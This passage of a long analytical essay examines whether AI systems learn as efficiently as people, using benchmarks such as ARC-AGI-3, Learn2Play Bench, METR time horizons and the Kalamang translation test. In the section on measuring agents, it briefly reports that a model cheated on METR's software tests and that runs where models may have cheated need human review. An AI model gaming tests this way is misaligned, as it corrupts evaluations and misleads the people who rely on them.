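Other tests could help, but they need human players too. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares agents on ARC-AGI-3 and on AGI Maze, which has 106 targets. Its score for AGI Maze uses the same squared ratio but replaces the human baseline with 70% of the moves the game allows. If the limit is 100 moves, an agent gets full marks for using 70 or fewer and 49% for using all 100. The researchers chose 70% after reviewing the AGI Maze team's own play and say it is not a calibrated human baseline.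 The score can therefore rank agents but can't establish that any of them learns as quickly as a person.

### Closed games and the next test

The games are also simpler than most things people learn. They are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and a player who sees a key open a door once can rely on it working again. Some information can still be hidden, as in the last level of one game, where fog covers everything except the player's immediate surroundings.

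Outside such games, one observation is often not enough. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to know whether a new display raises the share of customers who buy something from 50% to 60%. After 100 customers, chance alone would typically move the result by about five percentage points, so the answer would still be uncertain. The shopkeeper could not work it out by reasoning without observing customers. ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to remember what they learn only until the game ends, whereas people at work need to use what they learned the day before.

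ARC Prize regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but, for reasons like these, does not call the model an AGI. At launch, it had already taken the same view of a top score, so it did not change its position in response to Astra's result.

But Astra's result weakens one of the foundation's earlier arguments. When the foundation released its human data, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A model now beats the human baseline, so the data no longer support that claim. The foundation's case has to rest on the other half of its definition, which requires a system to learn any skill a human can, not only one kind of game.

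The foundation is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Such tests would be harder to prepare for, but they would be further from the way ordinary people learn. Hardly anyone tested at the San Francisco centre could have improved an AI model or invented something new in 90 minutes, so the human baseline would have to come from experts who had spent years learning their field.

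## Can AI learn a job, a road or a robot's body as people do?

Unlike an ARC-AGI-3 game, a job lasts for months, has many unwritten rules, and can't be restarted after a bad mistake. An employee who learns in March that a client hates phone calls should still know it in June.

### Three ways to keep what a model learns

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release. Someone who wants the model to learn a job can keep everything relevant in its input, have it write notes for later, or retrain it.

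A long input lets the model learn in context from the original evidence, including every correction it has received. But inputs have a maximum length. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person who works eight hours a day takes in about 2 million words in six months, or roughly 3 million tokens, not counting anything they see. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of 26 models, uses inputs of up to a million tokens. The models ranked differently at a million tokens than at 128,000, and how much ability a model lost depended heavily on the skill.

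Models can also struggle with much shorter inputs. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models got more than 70% of tasks right with 8,000 tokens of material. In the longer tests, leading models were two to three times as accurate as open models, so the open models were right at most half the time. When the material exceeded a model's limit, the software cut off the earliest part, and the model had to use its tools again to recover it.

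Notes take up less room and can last indefinitely, but they preserve only what seemed important when the model wrote them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compacts long sessions into summaries. Patel found that it often undid hard-won improvements he had made with it, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

Retraining changes a model's parameters, so the model keeps what it learned without using space in the input. Retraining usually takes many examples, though, and training on new material can damage old skills. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989.

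*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) reduced the number of examples needed. The method starts with a text, such as a rulebook, and three sample questions. A model splits the text into separate rules, picks a few that belong together and writes a new question to which they apply. It then checks which rules the question requires and answers it while seeing only those. The researchers then train the model to give the same answer without seeing any rules.

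They tried this on 30 discount rules for a shop and about 20,000 tokens of regulations on basketball trades, among other material. With up to 16,000 invented questions, a model of 8 billion parameters roughly matched or beat the same model given the text in its prompt. This is an advance for knowledge that someone has already written down. A new employee also has to learn things that aren't in any rulebook, which three sample questions would not supply.

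### Patel's case against models as employees

In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel made the best-known argument that these methods are inadequate. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy his transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, but his main complaint was that they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked.

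Models did improve within a session. After Patel rewrote a few of a model's paragraphs, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it had lost this understanding of his taste by the end of the session. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions alone.

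Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In December 2025, he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning could take another five to ten years.

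The saxophone comparison works well for physical skills, which are hard to put into words. It works less well for office work, because the "next student" is the same model and can read the teacher's instructions and a full record of the earlier attempts, including the final versions that Patel preferred.

In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast post, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful but disputed that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from it. He thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each result, but he regards these as differences of degree that are already shrinking. He suspected that some simple fine-tuning would solve Patel's podcast problems and that nobody had yet made this easy to use. He also thought it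 very plausible that better continual learning would come from extending in-context learning.

Another reply came from someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. He gave a 50% chance of continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to be speeding up AI research by then. In the scenario, developers retrain a model on new data, some of it from real jobs, at first weekly and later daily.

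### Playing the same game ten times

Tests from 2026 show how far a model with fixed parameters can improve by keeping records. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 text games with rules that nobody could guess from ordinary knowledge. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work does not. Each player plays each game five times, or ten if it is hard, and must work out the rules from the results.

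The researchers tested several models and harnesses, and recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. The table gives scores adjusted to a common scale. The gain is the average score over the last two or three plays minus the average over the first two or three.

| Player | Best play | Average play | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
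| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, full record of earlier plays in its input | 60.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory of earlier plays | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

OpenCode is an open-source harness that lets a model keep files and run programs. Claude Opus 5 did not improve at all without memory between plays, so most of its improvement in the other rows must come from what it kept. This is good evidence that models can get better with practice without retraining.

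The leading agents in Li and colleagues' study probably learn its games better than most of the students did. Even the best five students, roughly the top fifth, had a lower peak on average than the three agents in the table that used Claude Code or OpenCode. Li and colleagues emphasise that top human players scored higher than any agent, but they picked the highest scorer among more than 20 students separately for each game, while each agent's result is an average over repeated trials. A student who was merely lucky in one game would count as its top player.

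The students' one clear advantage was their willingness to try something else. After a worse result, the top three students reached a new personal best on the next play 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. In a game about making gems, one Claude Opus 5 agent failed several times, decided that more valuable gems were impossible and kept making the ones it knew. Agents did better in games that required long sequences of steps or exact calculation. In one such game, some students stopped testing their ideas, so patience may explain part of the difference.

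The same experiments show that a model can learn less from notes than from full records. When Li and colleagues gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 full records of its earlier plays, it gained 16.9 points. With four methods that turned those plays into lessons, rules or procedures, it gained between 1.8 and 14.8 points. One such method, used with Claude Opus 5, turned a single failed combination of ingredients into a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. But Opus 5 gained about as much from two kinds of written lessons as from full records.

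At work, the details usually change while the rules stay the same. A shop assistant, for example, serves new customers all day under the same returns policy. The researchers imitated this by changing the characters or layout between plays. Claude Sonnet 5 then improved by 2.2 points per play instead of 4.9, and some agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed. Claude Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.1 points per play to 3.5, and in one game it correctly applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones.

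So keeping records can be enough for a strong model to learn from experience, at least over ten plays of a text game. But Patel's video editor would have to learn from six months of experience, most of it irrelevant to any particular decision, and from audience reactions that depend on much more than the editing.

### Six hundred work assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 projects, each with five linked assignments, for 89 occupational roles. In one project, an engineer maintains an old processor design. The agent must first find which later bug fixes matter for the company's chips. It must then diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old design, prepare a security review and write a correction notice for customers, using its earlier findings at each stage.

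An agent can start the next assignment only after passing the current one, which requires satisfying every item on a checklist averaging about 27 items. The agents kept their notes from one project to the next, but their parameters stayed fixed. The best of them, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback. It finished all five assignments in 23.3% of projects.

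The second figure understates how well agents learn over a long project, because an agent must succeed five times in a row. The table shows how often Opus 5 passed each assignment, first as a share of all projects and then as a share of projects in which it had passed the previous assignment.

| Assignment | Passed, of all projects | Passed, of those it reached |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86% | 86% |
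| Second | 57% | 66% |
| Third | 39% | 69% |
| Fourth | 33% | 85% |
| Fifth | 23% | 70% |

The agent's success rate does not decline steadily after the first assignment. The later checklists are longer, so experience could be helping the agent keep up with harder work. It is equally possible that the agent had already dropped out of the projects it found hardest. To measure what the agent's retained knowledge contributed, the CLE Team says, one would have to erase its memory before each project and compare the results.

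The main results also compare AI systems only with one another. A human professional who had never seen the checklist might well miss one item in 27. The automatic grader can also err. It agreed with people on 96.9% of individual items, and a single wrong mark can fail a whole assignment. The exam is good evidence that agents often fail at long projects, but it does not yet show that they learn from such projects more slowly than people do.

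### Learning a language from one book

*Machine Translation from One Book*, a test by Tanzer and colleagues, directly compares a person with models at learning Kalamang. This Indonesian language has virtually no presence on the web, so pretraining should have taught models almost nothing about it. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the test supplies a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with translations. A linguist who didn't speak Kalamang learned from the same materials as the models.

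The usual score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation overlaps with a correct one in short sequences of letters. Tanzer and colleagues reported scores for translation into Kalamang of 45.8 for their best model and 57.0 for the linguist. Google later reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

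The model appeared to have learned a language from a textbook as well as a person does. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which part of the textbook the model had used. They gave the book's example sentences and its explanations of grammar separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model. They used a stricter score that takes word order into account, so the figures below aren't comparable with those above.

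| What the model received | Score into Kalamang |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 |
| Translated example sentences with word-by-word notes | 33.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 |

The explanations made up most of the book but added only 0.7 points to the score from the examples alone. A small translation program that the researchers trained on the examples scored within 0.2 points of Gemini, which had the whole book. However, the researchers found that models given information about grammar in a suitable form could use it for other tasks, such as telling a correct sentence from a scrambled one.

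Aycock and colleagues also criticise the human comparison. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the linguist may have learned from some of them while taking it. In Google's evaluation, the same person rated both the model's translations and their own.

These are good reasons to doubt that Gemini studied the grammar as a linguist would. They don't greatly weaken the evidence of sample efficiency, because about 1,200 example sentences is still very little to learn translation from. But a model that relies on examples may have trouble with sentences unlike them. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 44.7 on Kalamang with the grammar and 58.2 when it also had extra translated sentences. On more complex humanitarian texts in Kanuri, a West African language, it scored only 23.4 with a grammar and 24.3 with translated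 sentences.

The linguist could presumably still read some Kalamang a week later, but Gemini lost the language as soon as the book was removed from its input. Asawa and colleagues retrained a small model on material that included Kalamang, and it did about as well from its parameters alone as it did with the material in its input. Models can therefore now learn a written language quickly and can also retain one, though retention took thousands of invented exercises.

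### Sutton and Javed on learning from experience

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks adding memory to a finished model is the wrong approach. He and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that never stop learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" because, he says, nobody before the AI boom would have thought there was any other kind.

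Their main argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is far more complex than any system or simulator, so whatever a system knows is an approximation and needs constant correction. For the same reason, they consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

The hypothesis is a strong argument against training a model once for every situation it will meet. It is less help in deciding how a system should store its corrections. The system could change its parameters during use, but it could also keep a note that a client hates phone calls, or be retrained every month. Changing parameters during use matters most when a lesson is hard to put into words and will be needed before the next retraining.

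Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is the obvious obstacle to constant changes. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which he developed with colleagues. The algorithm regularly resets a few little-used parts of a network to help it keep learning new things. It is still unclear whether the same ideas would protect old skills in a very large model.

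Sutton and Javed aim to build a system with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. According to the LessWrong essay on sample efficiency, continual learning would probably take far more computation than such a system would use. If the essay is right, a machine could learn on the job from as little experience as a person needs and still cost too much to use in most jobs.

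### Twenty hours at the wheel

Driving is harder to learn from text or notes, and mistakes can kill people. Patel says in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. The LessWrong essay reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software.

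Driving for 20 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles. Patel accepts that the teenager's earlier life may count as training, but says that the companies have still needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. One can check this claim against the roughly 93,000 waking hours that someone awake 16 hours a day has had by the age of 16.

| | Hours of driving, at 30 mph | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
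|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Tesla's ratio falls within Patel's range, but Waymo's road miles give a much smaller one. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, and counting those would add about 360 to its ratio for each billion.

Counting the teenager's whole life favors the machines in this comparison, since most of it had nothing to do with roads. But road miles are a poor measure of how much data the companies needed. Waymo's cars covered their 200 million miles when they could already drive alone, and Tesla may not have trained on most of its customers' miles. Serious crashes are so rare that a company needs a huge number of miles to check that its cars are safer than people, however quickly the cars learned. People don't expect a teenager with 20 hours of practice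 to be as safe as an experienced driver.

The LessWrong essay suggests another explanation, that the software has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has more than 4,000 times as many connections. Smaller models need more data to perform equally well, so the companies may be making up for a small network by training it on a huge number of miles.

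This probably explains part of the gap. If driving followed the scaling law for text, which nobody has shown, a larger network might reduce the data needed by a factor of roughly 55 to 100, about as much as the law allows for Llama 3.1 8B. That could explain Waymo's ratio of 70 but not Tesla's 3,600.

Researchers could also test a larger learner than the car's computer can run, either in a simulator or with a bigger computer in a van on a test track. So the computer's small size doesn't counter Byrnes's argument that if any known general learner could learn to drive as a teenager does, somebody would already have shown it. The scaled-up EfficientZero V2 that the essay's author has in mind would need over a thousand times the memory in Tesla's cars, but nobody has tested it on larger hardware either.

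Byrnes's inference isn't conclusive. Waymo and Tesla wanted a working product and had plenty of driving data, so they had little reason to find out how few miles would be enough. But driving is a problem for the essay, which says that the main thing language models lack is a learned world model. By its own account, both companies already train their software in one, and the software still hasn't made anything like a teenager's progress. Byrnes is right about what machines have demonstrated so far, though what they lack could still be size rather than a new algorithm.

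### An unfamiliar arm

Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person can learn to operate any humanoid robot or robot arm remotely within hours, but that millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI to carry out complex, open-ended tasks with the same machines. He gives this as the reason robots aren't already doing useful work everywhere.

The comparison is most persuasive as evidence about hardware. If a person can fold laundry through a robot's arms, the arms are good enough for the task and the robot lacks the software. The ratio of the operator's hours of learning to the software's millions of hours is less informative, because the two are learning different things. The operator already knows what a shirt is, how cloth hangs and what a neat pile looks like, and only has to learn how the controls move the arms. The software may have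 to learn much of that background knowledge from the demonstrations.

Suppose the operator is 25 and needs five hours. A million hours of demonstrations is 200,000 times that, but only about seven times the operator's 146,000 waking hours. The data gap is small by the second measure, yet the robot still can't do what the operator can. Such ratios understate the difference, because they compare the experience the person needed to succeed with an amount that wasn't enough for the machine. Patel doesn't name any datasets, so the figure of millions of hours is only a rough guide.

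A fairer test would take software that can already handle objects with one robot arm, give it an unfamiliar arm, and count the hours it needs to do as well as a new human operator. Li and colleagues use a similar case to explain why they study learning from experience. An agent faced with unfamiliar robot controls would have to try each command and watch which joints moved. They then tested their agents on text games, where a failed attempt does no damage and the next can begin at once, whereas a robot that breaks a glass has to wait for someone to clean up before it can try again.

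## Does working without rest, faster and in many copies make up for inefficient learning?

A company whose systems learn inefficiently can still give them more experience than a person gets in the same number of days. Machines have four advantages here, which people often treat as one: they need no rest, they can work faster than people, many copies can run at once, and the copies can share what each has learned.

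None of these makes a learner more sample-efficient. They affect learning speed, because they reduce the calendar time that a given amount of experience takes:

calendar days = hours of experience needed ÷ (hours a day × speed × number of copies)

Speed is 1 for a machine that works at a person's pace. Dividing by the number of copies makes sense only if the copies pool what they learn. Otherwise, if 1,000 copies practice for an hour each, every copy is still a beginner.

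### Rest and speed

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so a machine that never stops can work 4.4 times as many hours. The ratio is larger for intense practice. In 1993, the psychologist Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported that the best violin students at a Berlin academy practised alone for about three and a half hours a day, and argued that people can't sustain much more than four. A machine could practise nearly seven times as long each day as those students did.

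People can't close this gap by working longer. In a 2014 paper, the economist John Pencavel studied records of British munitions workers from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. After that, each extra hour added less, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56.

But sleep helps people retain what they learned during the day, and they also learn outside working hours. A person awake for 16 hours a day has 5,840 waking hours a year, and a machine that never rests has only 1.5 times as many. Going without rest therefore gives the machine between 1.5 and 7 times as many hours as a person, depending on which human hours one counts. That advantage is small if the machine needs 1,000 times as much experience.

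Machines also have downtime, though for different reasons than people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, typically runs a model about 1,000 times on its test tasks. In theory this takes about a day, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process takes one to two weeks or more. The software that runs the tasks breaks down, some tasks need repairs, and several people have to review any run in which the model may have cheated.

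METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They write code more quickly and take fewer actions, often producing in one go what a programmer would build up in stages. This speed saves time only when the learner sets the pace, not when it has to wait for a client to answer an email or for concrete to dry.

### A thousand copies

Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a skill and a machine needs a million. The table shows how long the learning takes.

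| Learner | Calendar time |
|---|---|
| Person, practising 2,000 hours a year | 6 months |
| One copy at human speed, without rest | 114 years |
| One copy at five times human speed | 23 years |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 42 days |
| 1,000 copies that share 20 places to practise | 5.7 years |
| The same, with the 20 places open 2,000 hours a year | 25 years |

With enough copies, the machine learns the skill in about a quarter of the time the person takes, despite being 1,000 times less sample-efficient. AlphaStar's 44 days of league training are a real example. Copying can therefore make up for very inefficient learning if the company can pay for the copies and has 1,000 places for them to practise. These places are easier to provide for a video game, where each is another computer, than for surgery, where each is an operating theatre with a patient who has consented to surgery by a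 beginner.

The 42-day estimate also depends on the copies sharing everything they learn. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave the best-known description of this advantage in a BBC interview in May 2023. He compared digital copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

Copies of a model can pool what they learn because they start with identical parameters. Each copy practises on different material and computes how its parameters should change. The training program averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, which leaves them identical and lets each benefit from all the practice. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to explain things to one another. Explaining is slow, but a teacher can put into one sentence a rule that took years to discover, while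 averaging passes on only what the copies have already learned from practice.

### Where copies don't help

Some lessons have to come in order, because a learner can't decide what to try next until it sees the last result. A manager who changes a bonus scheme must wait to see how the staff respond before improving it. Suppose only 1% of the million hours is like this. Those 10,000 hours take 417 days, however many copies there are. The other 990,000 hours take 1,000 copies another 41 days, so the total is about 15 months instead of 42 days.

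METR similarly doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Rare events are another difficulty. If a machine develops a certain fault once in 20,000 hours of operation and the learner has to see it 1,000 times, the learner needs 20 million hours of experience, which would take 1,000 copies more than two years. Copies working in different places do help, since each may encounter the fault independently, but they don't help with events that affect everyone at once. If a bank had 1,000 copies trading during a financial crisis, together they would have experienced only one crisis.

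Experiments can also take a fixed amount of time. Working faster would not shorten a trial that follows patients for two years, although copies could run other trials at the same time. Many of the jobs that are hardest to simulate, such as running a company or bringing up a child, combine these problems.

### Working all night without learning

A model can also work continuously without learning from the work. Because its parameters are fixed, a night's work leaves it unchanged unless someone has kept notes for it or retrained it. In Li and colleagues' text games, Claude Opus 5 did not improve with practice when it had no memory of earlier plays.

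AI agents working in parallel can accumulate a lot of experience. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report, says OpenAI's own agents do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That is about 46 hours, so the agents of 100 researchers would do more than two years of full-time human work every day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

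The agents share what they learn, in Hinton's sense, only if OpenAI trains a model on the records of their work. Even then, they can't use the lessons until the next version of the model, whereas an employee can use a lesson the next day. When copies work for different companies, their developer may not be allowed to pool the records.

### Measuring how long agents can keep going

A model can work without tiring, and given the same input, it is equally capable at any hour. During a long task, however, its input fills up with old attempts and mistakes, and the summaries that replace them can leave out something important. An agent could therefore get worse during a task even though the underlying model stays the same.

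The most widely used evidence comes from METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to each agent's success rate:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the agent usually finishes much sooner.

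*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons have grown faster since then. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours soon afterwards.

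The newer figures are very uncertain. Lee notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

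Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly.

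METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models are still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

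### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail at longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would take. The chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 0.5<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

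Suppose an agent is as likely to fail in the first hour of a task as in the last, and has a 50% chance of completing one day's work. It then has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task and about a 3% chance of completing a five-day task. The agent doesn't tire, but it fails more often at long tasks because they offer more opportunities to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all 100 steps of a task right only 37% of the time.

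High reliability then requires much shorter tasks. An agent with a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks would reach 80% on tasks of about five hours, 99% on tasks of 14 minutes and 99.9% on tasks of less than a minute and a half. Few employers would leave an agent to work alone overnight if half of its work might be wrong.

The model assumes that a mistake in any part ruins the whole task. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can keep working for much longer, which is presumably how Claude Opus 4.7 got through about 112,000 steps of *Pokémon Red*. Mistakes in that game rarely cause anything worse than lost time.

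Ord has since changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) fitted the same data with a more flexible curve, which adds a number *k* to show how the failure rate changes during a task:

chance of success = 0.5<sup>(*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. Fatigue would give a *k* above 1, because the agent would become more likely to fail as it went on. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every AI model. The value was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. These results convinced Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. The table shows what these values would mean for an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon.

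| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

If these figures are right, people sustain their performance better than agents on very long tasks, despite needing rest. This may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. But METR's human curve combines people of different abilities, and Ord points out that this alone would make the curve fall more slowly.

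### Do the curves show what happens within a task?

A similar problem affects the curves for agents. If the failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten hours, the average success rate is 72% for tasks that take one hour and 41% for tasks that take four. A constant failure rate based on the one-hour tasks would predict 26% for the four-hour tasks. The agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on because the long tasks it completes are mostly the easier ones, with the ten-hour half-life.

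Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that it undermines the later conclusion, because curves like Hamilton's are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Repeated runs provide more information, because two attempts at the same task will usually have the same result if success depends on the task, but will often differ if it depends on chance.

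A model's repeated attempts at the same task agree surprisingly often. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR reports that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually makes six attempts at each task. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result only about 3% of the time.

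Copies of one model tend to fail at the same tasks, which limits how much running more of them helps. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three copies would succeed 87.5% of the time. If the model instead always solved a third of tasks, never solved another third and had a 50% chance on the rest, three copies would solve only 62.5%. Someone would still have to recognise the correct answer. Three people with different training might do better.

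Zhao finds no model in METR's repeated runs whose failure rate clearly falls as a task goes on. For the five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, the rate seems to rise, as it would if agents performed worse the longer they worked or their mistakes built up. In the newer release, this result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. The analysis also relies on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that hard tasks are equally common at every length. A rising rate could also mean that longer tasks are disproportionately harder for AI. To settle whether agents perform worse as they work, researchers would have to give them the same task at several lengths, many times each.

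### Unattended work at OpenAI and Google

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the messier research tasks that the company's staff give to agents. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

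Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The October figure of 46% should therefore fall to about 21% for the longer tasks, well below the actual 35%. The agents don't seem to fail at a higher rate as they work longer, but their success also varies greatly with the kind of task. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Monitoring can take hours but require few decisions, so tasks like this could keep the success rate high for long work. iXBT also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

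The agents are much less impressive when they have to be reliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible instructions. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on those that would take a person four hours.

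This makes unattended work less useful than you would expect from the number of hours. More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers run at least 16 agents at once. If one of these researchers left 16 agents overnight with tasks of four to eight hours, five or six would typically succeed, and the researcher would have to spend part of the morning finding out which.

### What extra hours achieve

Even an agent that works reliably without rest may gain less from each extra hour than a person does. METR tested this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in AI research, such as making a program run faster. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

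In RE-Bench, people and AI agents could both divide their hours among separate attempts and keep the best result. Extra time therefore helped the agents much as extra copies would, and less than a growing understanding of the problem helped people. But those agents used models from 2024, and newer models can complete far longer tasks.

METR's newer "expenditure horizon" compares agents and people by money instead of hours. It is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement, with the agent cheaper below that amount and the person cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that a 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500.

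Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. At the human rate, $10,000 would pay for an improvement of about 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were due to chance. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

The comparison may be unfair to the models. They started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, and the human estimate may partly reflect earlier gains that were easier to find. Newer models might also do better. But the result fits RE-Bench, where agents were also good value for small improvements and gained less from larger budgets.

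Additional hours help even less when an agent can't tell whether its work is good. Newsroom America reports that models in METR's November update had to design new tests for AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Running more copies would have produced more designs for the staff to read, but a model that can't recognise a useful test can't learn from the extra attempts unless someone else judges them.

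## Would passing or failing a learning test tell us whether AI is general or transformative?

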